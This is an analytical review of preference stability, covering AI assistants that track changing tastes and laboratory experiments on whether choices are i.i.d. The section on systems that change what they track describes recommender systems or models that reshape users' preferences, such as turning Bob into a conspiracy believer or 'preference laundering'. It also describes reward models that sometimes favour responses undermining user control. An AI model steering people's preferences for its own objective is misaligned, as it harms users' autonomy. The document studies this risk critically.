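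Kate's correction about coffee reports a new preference, but her correction about tea may describe a taste she has always had when sleepy, so discounting older answers until Coke faded out would have been a mistake. A written note can record that condition, whereas a window or a discount only reflects a difference between recent and older answers.

The switch to coffee shows why asking beforehand isn't enough. The assistant had no reason to ask, because its notes were clear, though out of date. Liang and colleagues express this in terms of dynamic regret, which compares a system with an ideal one that always knows the person's current preferences. If $u_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person at time $t$, and $a_t$ is what the system did, then

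$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \max_a u_t(a) - u_t(a_t) \Big].$$

Ordinary regret compares the system with the best single action for the whole period. If someone wants coffee for 50 days and tea for the next 50, a system that always serves coffee has no ordinary regret, since no other single drink would have done better. Its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best drink for each day, is 50 if each correct drink earns one point.

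Liang and colleagues prove that an assistant that receives no corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the length of the period, even if preferences change only once. An assistant that rewrites its notes after each correction makes at most one mistake per change, as long as the notes leave no other doubt about what to do. In simulated household and shopping tasks, the assistant that both asked questions and accepted corrections outperformed versions that did only one of these or had no memory.

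In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) avoid both retraining and notes. They feed a few of a person's comparisons into a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, and it predicts that person's next choice. They prove that their transformer can remain wrong about a new person even after unlimited comparisons, and that adding response times solves the problem because they reveal how strong each preference is. They present this as a limit of binary choices, which seems too strong because the proof concerns a simplified single-layer network. If a person's choices follow an unchanging Bradley–Terry model, fitting that model directly to enough varied comparisons would recover the right utilities.

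### What forgetting costs

All of these methods throw away or play down old answers, which is a waste if the person hasn't changed. Let today's probability of choosing A be 0.7, and let the analyst estimate it by the share of As among the last $w$ answers. The answers are independent, but the probability has been rising by $\delta$ per answer. The average answer in the window is $(w+1)/2$ occasions old, so the estimate is too low by $\delta(w+1)/2$ on average. The expected squared error is

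$$\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{w} + \left( \frac{\delta\,(w+1)}{2} \right)^2,$$

where the bar denotes an average over the window. The first term is the variance, which falls as the window gets longer. The second is the squared bias, which grows. The table gives the square root of the sum, which is the typical size of the error.

| | Last 10 answers | Last 40 answers | Last 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
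| No change | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rise of 0.2 over 100 answers | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Rise of 0.5 over 100 answers | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

For a stable but inconsistent person, the ten-answer window has three times the error of the plain average over 100. For someone whose probability has risen by half, the plain average is by far the worst. If the change is eight times slower, the best window is about four times as long. *BECON* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that pursue several goals while the user's priorities and budget drift. The sampling error of a history of length $L$ falls as $L^{-1/2}$, while its staleness grows in proportion to $L$.

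Discounting has a similar drawback. With one answer per time step and $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 39 answers, however long the record is. Yet Son and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not change. One likely reason is that they had 10,000 comparisons, and discounting left them with the equivalent of about 3,900. They also scored only whether the model picked the preferred response, so an estimate of 0.6 scored as well as the true value of 0.7. An assistant that has seen 30 choices by one person has much less data to spare.

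A memory that always keeps the latest statement is a window of length one. Suppose Kate wants Coke on 90% of days and Sprite on the rest, at random. An assistant that brings whatever she wanted the day before is wrong whenever two successive days differ, which happens on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of days. One that always brings Coke is wrong on only 10%. The guarantee of one mistake per change doesn't help here, because each switch to Sprite and each switch back to Coke counts as a change of preference. Liang and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a correction is worth storing, which would help if Kate mentioned that she wanted Sprite only for today.

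A model can keep more of what it has learned by forgetting selectively. Someone who used to want short answers from a chatbot and now wants detailed ones probably cares about accuracy as much as before. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a system that chooses between chatbot responses and tracks its uncertainty about each kind of feature separately. Normally this uncertainty can only shrink as ratings come in. When a prediction is worse than usual for a given user, the system increases its uncertainty about the features of that response and leaves the rest unchanged. It then tries more responses of the kind it got wrong.

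They tested it on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, and simulated a change by reversing all the ratings of half the users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the responses it chose had an average rating of 0.641. A similar system that updated its predictions but never experimented scored 0.601, the best sliding window 0.560, and random choice 0.542. When no preferences changed, the selective method scored 0.681 and the system that never experimented 0.684, so experimenting made results only slightly worse for stable users.

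This is good evidence against forgetting everything at the same rate, but the test doesn't quite match the argument for the method, because a user whose every rating flips has changed completely rather than in one respect. The trigger may also respond to noise, since a user with stable but erratic tastes will often produce errors above their own average.

One drawback of tracking is that it requires experimentation. A system that receives ratings only for what it shows must sometimes show items it would not otherwise choose, to discover whether tastes have changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed rate of experimentation is best for both stable and changing users, so they tie the rate to each user's recent prediction errors. *PREFER* (2026), a system that writes personalised summaries of product reviews, shows the risk of experimenting too little. When a simulated user's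 interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, the version that selected review excerpts partly at random adapted after a lag, while the other version recovered less well.

However, Huleihel and colleagues were surprised to find that their restarting algorithm beat the static ones on real-world data sets even when preferences did not change. Perhaps restarts also undo early mistakes in grouping users. The calculation above compares two averages of the same answers, but recommender algorithms differ in many other ways, so a tracking algorithm can still perform better when preferences are stable.

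### When the system changes what it tracks

In the calculations so far, preferences change for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Let $\theta_t$ now be the person's preferences at time $t$, $s_t$ the state of the world and $a_t$ the system's action. The action can affect $\theta_{t+1}$ as well as $s_{t+1}$. A system that tracks preferences perfectly and tries to satisfy them over time maximises

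$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $R_{\theta_t}$ is the value of what happens by the person's preferences at that moment.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a believer who wants more. The first such recommendation is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 to him as a believer. If the objective is to maximize the sum of these values, the best policy over three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

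Dynamic regret does not capture the problem, because it measures each action against the person's preferences at that moment. If an assistant persuaded Kate to like the only drink in the house, its regret would be zero from then on.

Serving only the preferences that a person has at the start, and ignoring later changes, doesn't always solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the system first measures his preferences, it will try to keep him one, and will steer him back if he begins to have doubts. Measuring his preferences again every year doesn't necessarily help, since each time he will ask for more of the same. Even acting on a sincere initial wish can harm the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry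 and keep him there.

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives. With a one-step horizon, converting Bob isn't worth the initial −100. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and reduces trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it even though a system with a longer horizon would not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

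| Preferences that the system serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those of each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Those at the end of the period | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Those at the start | Can lock Bob in, or make Derek miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Those of each moment, provided the system does not alter their course | Often permits only doing nothing |
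| Those of this moment, with no regard to the future | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| All that the person might have, none of which may fare worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The argument proves that each objective can fail, but not how often. The examples are deliberately simple, and the analysis assumes that the system knows what preferences people might have and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this makes their conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. That is a fair reply about the choice of objective, but it leaves open whether systems in use can change anyone's preferences enough to exploit the flaws.

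Son and colleagues answer the objection in part by noting that they train on comparisons people have already made and then deploy a model that no longer adapts. Such a model can't reshape the preferences in its own training data. But the next round of comparisons may come from people who have used the model for a year, and discounting old comparisons would give their answers the most weight.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on a person's preferences without forbidding it. The method measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline, then caps how far the system may move them in one step and in total. This would allow Bob to develop new interests gradually. The cap is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what the same person would have wanted without the system, although a company could estimate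 the average effect by withholding the system from randomly chosen users. The cap also treats a helpful influence, such as that of a good teacher, the same as a harmful one of equal size, so choosing the baseline and limits still requires judging which changes are good.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards what suits its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes.

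*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence on whether current training rewards responses that could undermine the user's own judgement or control. The researchers generated several responses to each of a set of artificial prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, and used a reward model to select the best. The reward model sometimes preferred responses that could undermine the user in this way over others, but showed no strong tendency to do so. The researchers suggest that the human comparisons used to train such reward models may mostly record satisfaction at the time and miss longer-term effects. Weighting recent comparisons more heavily would not correct this, because a new comparison made straight after reading a response would miss those effects too.

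## Whether laboratory choices violate the assumptions

The four views differ first on whether one person's answers in a laboratory are in fact i.i.d. Much of the argument concerns the Illinois experiment, in which Regenwetter and colleagues spaced out the repetitions to make the assumption plausible but didn't test it.

In 2011 Birnbaum tested the i.i.d. assumption by comparing students' answers across 20 rounds, each of which showed all ten pairs in a set once. If answers are i.i.d., a student's answers in round 3 should resemble those in round 4 no more than those in round 18. Birnbaum counted each student's matching answers for all 190 pairs of rounds in the first set of cash gambles. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement between two rounds fell as the number of rounds separating them grew, and the median correlation was −0.58. If rises and falls were equally likely, 15 or more falls would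 occur with probability 0.004.

The correlation of −0.58 mostly reflects how steadily agreement declined, rather than how much. It comes from average agreement at each distance, and averaging removes much of the noise. A student whose agreement fell smoothly from 82% to 79% could have a correlation near −1.

### Two tests that shuffle the answers

Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, turned this comparison into a formal test and added a second one. Let $x_{ij}$ be 0 or 1 according to which gamble the student chose on question $j$ in round $i$. The number of questions on which rounds $i$ and $k$ disagree is

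$$z_{ik} = \sum_j (x_{ij} - x_{kj})^2.$$

If a student's answers are i.i.d., every ordering of the 20 answers to a question is equally likely. So a computer shuffles the answers to each question separately among the rounds and recalculates the $z_{ik}$. It does this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Birnbaum adapted this method from Smith and Batchelder (2008).

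One test uses the variance of the $z_{ik}$. The person from the first section wakes up bold or cautious at random and reverses all three answers when the mood changes, so any two days disagree on either none of the questions or all three, and $z$ has a variance of 2.25. Shuffling breaks the link between the questions and lowers the variance to about 0.75. The other test uses the correlation between the gap separating two rounds and the average number of reversals at that gap. (Birnbaum now counted reversals instead of agreements, so the median of −0.58 became +0.58.) This test would not detect the moody person, whose mood today is unrelated to yesterday's, but it can detect someone who changes gradually.

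Neither test distinguishes a failure of independence from a failure of stationarity. If a student becomes more likely halfway through the session to take the riskier gamble on two questions, the answers to those questions will look dependent over the whole session even if every answer is independent. Pooling answers from two kinds of people has the same effect. The tests can also miss a person who alternates between two sets of preferences that differ on just one question.

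The variance test was significant at the 5% level for four of the 18 students and the correlation test for six. Eight students failed at least one of the two tests. The clearest case was the second student, whose first three or four rounds resembled one another but not the dozen that followed. None of the 100,000 shuffles matched the variance in that student's real answers.

### A test that the data passed

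Cha and colleagues, who included Regenwetter, replied in 2013 that the same data pass a different test "with flying colors". This one, also from Smith and Batchelder, takes a single question and counts the reversals $A$ between one showing and the next. Twenty showings give 19 chances to reverse. If the person chooses the first gamble with a constant probability $\theta$, independently each time, the expected count is

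$$E(A) = 19 \times 2\theta(1-\theta) = 38\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

Cha and colleagues estimated $\theta$ from the choice proportion and rejected i.i.d. whenever the count was more than two standard errors from this value. They ran 540 tests, one for each of 30 questions for each of 18 students, and rejected i.i.d. in 17 of them, or about 3%. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so they saw no reason to doubt the assumption.

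In the appendix to his 2013 paper, Birnbaum objects that testing one question at a time cannot detect dependence between questions. He is right, and the moody person would pass such a test because that person's answers to any single question are i.i.d. But Birnbaum also believes that preferences drift, and drift does affect answers to single questions, so a good enough test of each question should detect it.

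The reversal test is a very poor test for drift. Suppose a student's probability of choosing A falls in equal steps from 0.7 at the first showing to 0.3 at the twentieth. If $p_t$ is the probability at showing $t$, the chance of a reversal at the next showing is

$$p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)\,p_{t+1} = \tfrac12 - 2\left(p_t-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_{t+1}-\tfrac12\right).$$

The expected number of reversals over the 19 steps is therefore 9.0, compared with 9.5 for a constant probability of 0.5. This difference is less than a quarter of the standard error, which is about 2.2, so the test would reject about as often as it does when the probability is constant.

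The test compares only choices at neighbouring showings, and drift hardly affects how often those differ. In this example they differ 47% of the time on average, while the first and last choices differ 58% of the time. Testing for a straight-line trend in each of ten such questions and pooling the results would detect the drift roughly 60% of the time. The reversal test does better with sudden changes. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through, the expected number of reversals falls to about 4, which would usually lead to a rejection.

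### The standard error of the reversal count

The published standard error has a problem of its own. Cha and colleagues derive it by adding up the variances of the 19 separate reversals "by independence", which gives

$$SE(A) = \sqrt{38\,\theta(1-\theta)\,\big[1-2\theta(1-\theta)\big]}.$$

But neighbouring reversals share a showing. Whether the student switches between showings 4 and 5, and whether they switch back between 5 and 6, both depend on the answer at showing 5. The covariance of two neighbouring reversals is

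$$\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)^2,$$

which is zero when $\theta = 0.5$ and positive for every other value strictly between 0 and 1. There are 18 neighbouring pairs of reversals, so the formula leaves out 36 times this amount from the variance. At $\theta = 0.9$ the published standard error is 1.7 and the correct one is 2.2.

This omission alone would make the test reject too often. In practice a second problem more than cancels it for one-sided questions, because $\theta$ is unknown and the estimate comes from the same 20 answers. Once the number of times the student chose each gamble is known, the number of reversals has much less room to vary. Someone who chose the less popular gamble only twice can't reverse more than four times. For any given split of the 20 answers, every order is equally likely under i.i.d., so counting the orders gives the exact chance of a false rejection:

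| Times the student chose the less popular gamble | Reversals that the test accepts | Reversals that are possible | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 5.1 to 13.9 | 1 to 19 | 7.0% |
| 7 of 20 | 4.3 to 13.0 | 1 to 14 | 4.4% |
| 4 of 20 | 2.0 to 10.1 | 1 to 8 | 0.4% |
| 2 of 20 | 0.1 to 6.8 | 1 to 4 | 0 |

When a student chose the same gamble in a question 18 times or more, their answers passed the test whatever their order. At least a quarter of the questions must have been this one-sided, because the average student, according to Birnbaum's figures, changed only about six of the 30 answers between one round and another.

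The same figure limits the expected number of false rejections. The test rejects most readily when a question splits ten to ten, and at most about 38% of the questions can have split that way. Even if that many did and the rest were unanimous, i.i.d. answers would produce about 14 rejections in 540 tests. The actual number was 17, which is not significantly more. But it is no longer fewer than chance would produce, so it gives the assumption little support.

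### Objections to the shuffling tests

Cha and colleagues also argued that Birnbaum's tests have unknown error rates. They simulated 3,000 i.i.d. data sets from each of several sets of choice probabilities, most of them estimated from real students, and ran his tests on them. At a nominal level of 5%, the variance test rejected i.i.d. between 4.2% and 5.6% of the time, and the correlation test between 4.3% and 6.4%. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 should make no difference, but for one student's probabilities the variance test's rejection rate fell from 5.6% to 4.2%.

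Changing both labels makes no difference, because two answers that disagree still disagree afterwards. Every $z_{ik}$ stays the same, so the gap between 5.6% and 4.2% can only be simulation noise. With 3,000 data sets, an exact 5% test would show a rate between about 4.2% and 5.8% in 95% of simulations, and nine of the ten rates lie in that range. Theory also supports the shuffling method. If answers are i.i.d., all orders of the same answers are equally likely, so the real order has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%, whatever the choice probabilities are. Even if the true error rate were as high as 6.4%, the 108 tests that Cha and colleagues ran on the real data (two for each student and set of gambles) would produce about seven false alarms, compared with the 29 significant results they found.

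Their better objection is that no student failed in all three sets. The computer interleaved the sets, so a student whose answers changed over the session should have changed in all three. They add that violations due to memory should be most common with the gift certificates, which are the easiest gambles to recognise, but that set produced no more violations than the others.

However, a weak test will seldom catch the same person three times. Counting a failure on either test, seven students failed in the first cash set, seven in the second and six with the gift certificates. If all 18 students had equally detectable violations and the results in the three sets were otherwise unrelated, the expected number failing in all three would be

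$$18 \times \frac{7}{18} \times \frac{7}{18} \times \frac{6}{18} \approx 0.9,$$

and the chance of finding nobody would be about 39%. The two cash sets, which look almost identical to a participant, also agree fairly well. Five students failed in both, where unrelated results would give two or three. The argument about memory misses Birnbaum's explanation too, since someone whose attitude to risk is changing has no reason to change more when the prize is a stack of paperbacks.

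Birnbaum responded by looking at the group as a whole and combining the sets. Reversals increased with the gap between rounds in 42 of the 54 data sets, and the median correlation was 0.39 in the second cash set and 0.63 for the gift certificates. When he analysed all 30 questions together, 13 of the 18 students failed at least one of the two tests at the 5% level. If the answers were i.i.d., we would expect fewer than two to do so. I.i.d. is therefore hard to defend as a literal description of these data.

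It is less clear that preferences kept changing throughout the session. Cha and colleagues reran the tests without each question's first four showings and saw no major differences. But by their reported p-values, the number of significant results fell from 29 to 13, and the second student's violations in the first cash set disappeared. Chance would produce about five significant results. The drop suggests that much of the change came early, as students got used to the task. Steady drift is also harder to detect in a shorter record, so the later rounds may still contain some.

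### Studies with more sessions

An experiment designed for the purpose can do much better than 20 showings in one sitting. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) reports three experiments with 136 students, who each came for two 90-minute sessions a week apart. The students chose between gambles from three sets of five. One set ran from a 50% chance of $100 to a 66% chance of $84. Each block included all ten pairs from a set twice, with the gambles in each pair swapped the second time. In the first two experiments, at least 76 other trials separated blocks that used the same set. The third mixed the sets in blocks of 107 trials to put more strain on memory.

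Students agreed with themselves more within a block than between blocks:

| | Agreement within a block | Agreement between blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 86% | 80% |
| Experiment 2 | 91% | 84% |
| Experiment 3 | 77% | 75% |

Under i.i.d. sampling, the two columns should differ only by chance. The true differences may be larger than they appear, because some students may press the same button whenever they are unsure. Such a student will contradict their own choices within a block, where the options swap positions, but repeat them between blocks.

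Eighteen students had at least one pair of blocks in which they gave opposite answers to all 20 choices. If answers were i.i.d., the probability of this for any given pair of blocks would be at most $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. Even if all 136 students had completed 20 blocks with each set, the expected number of complete reversals in the whole study would be fewer than 0.1. Birnbaum and Bahra counted 410. One student finished the first day with all 60 answers consistent with a perfect ranking in each set. A week later, this student began with the same rankings in two of the three sets, then changed during the session until all 60 answers were the opposite of those at the end of the first day.

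The count of 410 overstates the evidence somewhat, because a student who holds one ranking for four blocks and then the opposite ranking for five contributes 20 complete reversals by changing their mind once. The gambles in each set lie along one trade-off, such as better odds against a bigger prize, so a student can reverse every answer just by switching from "take the bigger prize" to "take the better odds". The switch might reflect a new attitude to risk or just boredom with the old rule, but the answers aren't i.i.d. in either case.

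In the shuffling tests, violations went well beyond these 18 students. Only 11 of the 136 had no violation significant at the 1% level. In the third experiment, 40 of the 42 students failed the variance test at the 5% level and 27 failed the correlation test. Some of the failures in the first two experiments may come from memory, because the same question returned within a block of about 25 trials. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the third experiment, which had longer, mixed blocks. It also doesn't easily explain why blocks closer together in time were more alike.

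A later study, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), followed fewer people for longer, with 22 people answering each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Butler and Pogrebna had designed the gambles for an earlier experiment to encourage cyclic choices. For example, one gamble pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, another pays £10 for certain, and a third pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. If the gambles are played independently, the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first.

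For 21 of the 22 people, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of 21 or more increases would be about 1 in 180,000. The trend was significant for 15 individuals. Four of the other seven gave answers consistent with a single, unchanging set of true preferences, in which case the true-and-error model also predicts i.i.d. answers. According to that model, 14 people changed their true preferences during the study. That count, unlike the trend across sessions, depends on the assumption that true preferences don't change within a session.

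### The choice just before

The evidence so far concerns slow change and leaves open whether making one choice affects the next. Wilcox tested this with 204 subjects, who each chose between a riskier and a safer lottery 100 times, in two runs of 50 with a short survey in between. Twelve target questions appeared at the same places in both runs, but the question just before each target differed. In one run, the risky lottery in that preceding question was so attractive that, on average, 87% of subjects took it. In the other, the safe lottery was the attractive one, and 85% took it. Each subject therefore usually answered the same target once after a risky choice and once after a safe choice.

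This worked in 76% of cases. In those cases, Wilcox scored the target +1 if the subject took the risky lottery only after a risky choice, −1 if the subject took it only after a safe choice, and 0 if the two answers matched. He scored all other cases 0, then averaged the 12 scores for each subject. A positive average means that the subject tended to persist, and a negative one means that the subject tended to alternate.

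The mean was 0.0069, with a standard error of 0.0084. Dividing by 0.76 converts this to an effect of 0.9 percentage points on the probability of choosing the risky lottery (95% confidence interval about −1.3 to 3.1). Wilcox had chosen the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting a dependence that doubled or halved the odds. He also found no drift. The share of subjects choosing the risky lottery differed by 0.4 percentage points between the first and second showings of the targets, with a standard error of 0.9.

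These results are compatible with Birnbaum's because Wilcox's design filters out slow change. Someone who is bold on Monday and cautious on Thursday, but comes to the laboratory only on Monday, is bold for both showings of every target, so their expected score is zero. Steady drift within the session also cancels out. The risky choice came before the first showing for six targets and before the second showing for the other six, so becoming more cautious raises a person's score on one set by about as much as it lowers it on the other.

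Moods that change between the two runs could produce an effect in Wilcox's test, but a small one. Suppose each subject is bold or cautious with equal probability, independently in each run. Bold subjects take the risky lottery in 60% of targets, 95% of the questions that favour it and 25% of those that favour the safe lottery. For cautious subjects the figures are 40%, 80% and 5%. These figures closely match the averages in the experiment. A risky choice just before a target is then only weak evidence of boldness, because nearly everyone takes the risky lottery when the question favours it. The 20-point difference between bold and cautious subjects in the targets would therefore produce an effect of about 2.3 percentage points. This lies inside Wilcox's confidence interval, and his test would detect it only about half the time.

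The drift result is an average over people, so it rules out a large shared shift, such as growing caution, which earlier experiments had found. But the average would also stay at zero if half of the subjects became bolder and the other half more cautious. The standard error implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the randomness of 12 answers, so real changes over 50 trials must have varied less.

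Wilcox points out a similar limit to his main result, since some people may persist while others alternate. He also had to assume that subjects' choices were not influenced by what they had chosen 50 trials earlier. The preceding question was always different, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people remember their answer to the same question. Within those limits, it provides good evidence that choosing between two lotteries has little effect, on average, on the next, different choice. That counts against the third view's explanation of why i.i.d. fails, at least in this setting, and leaves changing preferences as the more likely cause.

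### A design that would separate the explanations

The most useful thing to measure is how often a person agrees with an earlier answer, as a function of the time between the two showings. Each explanation predicts a different curve:

| | Two showings in the same session | Two showings in different sessions |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. answers | The same agreement at every gap | The same again |
| New preferences drawn for each session | High agreement at every gap | Lower agreement, whatever the number of sessions between |
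| Gradual drift | Agreement falls slowly as the gap grows | Agreement keeps falling as sessions get further apart |
| Memory of earlier answers | High agreement at short gaps only | Low agreement |

Birnbaum's study of 22 people already showed each question twice per session, over repeated sessions. A decisive version would also randomly vary the number of trials between the two showings, for instance 5, 25 or 100. In 2011 Birnbaum doubted that three intervening trials, or even 75, would guarantee independence, and proposed testing the effect of spacing instead of assuming it. Random gaps would provide that test. The experimenter could also choose the preceding question at random, as Wilcox did, and place it one, five or 20 trials before the target to see how long any influence lasts.

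The number of sessions matters more than the number of people, because the dispute is about individuals. With 20 questions shown twice in each of 30 sessions, every person provides 600 pairs of answers from the same session. If agreement is around 86%, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points if the pairs are independent, and somewhat more if they are not. That is precise enough to detect, in a single person, a drop between sessions of six or seven points, the size Birnbaum and Bahra found in their first two experiments. To allow for dependence between answers in the same session, the analyst would shuffle whole sessions instead of single answers when testing for drift. The analyst should also examine the first few sessions separately, since the Illinois data suggest that people may change most while getting used to the task.

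## Whether preferences stay fixed between recording and use

Most people whose choices train a model answer each question only once, and the model may stay in use for months or years. A hospital might record its doctors' judgements in March and still use the fitted model in September. Even if every doctor's answers in March were i.i.d., the choice probabilities could have changed by September.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only kidney available. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, life years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the scenarios came up twice in every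 session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

### Two measures of stability

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and picks Patient A eight times has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest in the two scenarios where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

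These figures understate how often people contradict themselves. If someone picks Patient A eight times out of ten, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers disagree, or 36%. The measure also can't exceed 50% and rarely gets close when there are few showings. A person who answered all six showings in three sessions by tossing a coin would have an average instability of only 34%, so 20% is more than half of what chance produces.

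The other measure, model stability, uses all 60 choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, then applied the models to 10,000 random pairs of patients. If two models agree on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the pairs and would agree on a share $p_{\text{exp}}$ by chance, their stability is

$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two models that agree on 85% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, have a stability of 0.7.

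Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), and gradual drift isn't the only possible cause. When someone completes five sessions, the first is in one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions and in the only pair four sessions apart. If people answered unusually at first because the task was new, agreement would fall with distance even if their preferences never changed afterwards. The students in the Illinois experiment may have changed in this way. The longest gaps also come only from the 132 people who completed all five sessions, who may differ from the rest.

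Two models of the same person can also disagree because 60 choices are too few to fit either one exactly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier kidney study by many of the same researchers, estimated this effect. Non-linear models fitted to different sessions of one person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. The figure was 88 or 89% for a simulated chooser who always applied the same rules, so imperfect fitting explains only part of the disagreement between real people's sessions.

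But the simulated chooser never made a mistake. A real person with fixed preferences who sometimes errs would also fall short of 88%, so a simulated chooser who errs as often as the participants did would be a fairer baseline. Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on about 74% of pairs. Those models used all of each person's sessions, which makes them less noisy. The gap between 80% and 74% therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

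### Why hard choices are less stable

People changed their answers more often in difficult scenarios, where a Bradley–Terry model gave the two patients similar scores. People whose choices depended on many features also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues argue from these associations that instability is not just random noise.

The associations show that instability follows a pattern, but they aren't evidence that preferences changed. Someone whose choices follow a fixed Bradley–Terry model is also less consistent when the options are close, choosing the preferred patient 95% of the time when the utility gap is 3 but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5. Part of the effect may also result from how difficulty is estimated, because a person who answers erratically gets small estimated weights for every feature, which make every scenario look close.

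Slips of the finger probably explain little of the instability. In the second of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Yet they departed from their usual answer to the three controversial scenarios 12–14% of the time. These departures also took longer than their usual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one scenario, which looks more like hesitation over a close call than carelessness.

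### Separating error from change

Because each scenario appeared twice per session, the kidney data could separate error from change. Let $D_w$ be the share of disagreements among pairs of answers from the same session, and $D_b$ the share among pairs from different sessions. Suppose that preferences hold within a session and that errors are independent, as in the true-and-error model. Then $D_w$ comes from error alone. If $c$ is the probability that the person's true preference differs between two sessions,

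$$D_b = D_w + c\,(1-2D_w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{D_b - D_w}{1-2D_w}.$$

If repeated answers disagreed 14% of the time within sessions and 20% of the time between them, the true preference would have changed between sessions in about 8% of comparisons. If both figures were 20%, there would be no sign of change.

Keswani and colleagues pool repeats within sessions with repeats between sessions when they measure response stability, so the 6–20% mixes error and change in unknown proportions. Their data would be well suited to comparing the two kinds of repeats, because the 404 people completed about 1,660 sessions, which contain nearly 10,000 pairs of answers to the same scenario in the same session. Boerstler and colleagues also showed each repeated scenario twice per session in their second experiment, and they too report pooled figures.

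When Birnbaum and Bahra's students judged gambles, agreement was two to seven percentage points lower between blocks than within them. Applying the formula to these results gives a $c$ of roughly 4–9%. If judgements about kidneys are similar, most of the changed answers were errors or close calls, and a minority reflected a change of preference.

### How quickly predictions get worse

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people stable on both measures and 153 unstable on both. A neural network fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was five points for GPT-2, a small, old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together.

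Neither gap shows that preferences changed, because a person whose preferences stay fixed can still be hard to predict. If someone picks one patient with a constant probability of 0.8, no model can predict that choice correctly more than 80% of the time. The limit is 95% for someone who picks that patient with a constant probability of 0.95.

A better test is to train a model on one session and see how it does in later ones. For the unstable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of choices since training in three of four cases. The increase was small, though. For models trained on the first session, the published regression implies the following error rates (if its logarithms are natural):

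| | Start of the second session | End of the fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable on both measures | 27% | 31% |
| Stable on both measures | 15% | 17% |

Most of the difference between the groups was therefore already there at the start of the second session. Some preferences may have changed in the two days between sessions, but if drift were the main reason for the errors, the models should have become much less accurate over the following week.

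### Simpler rules and shifting weights

The models fitted to each session also suggest how people's choices changed. Keswani and colleagues measured how evenly each person's choices drew on the eight features. Among people with stable responses, choices tended to draw on the features less evenly from one session to the next, because the most important feature gained weight. Someone might begin by considering dependants, waiting time and life years gained, and end up considering almost only life years. A group of 55 people with unstable responses but stable models kept using many features. So did the 153 who were unstable on both measures, but their weights varied a lot between sessions.

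The narrowing could be a real change in how people decide. It could also mean that they answered more consistently, because erratic answers spread the estimated weights over features people don't care about.

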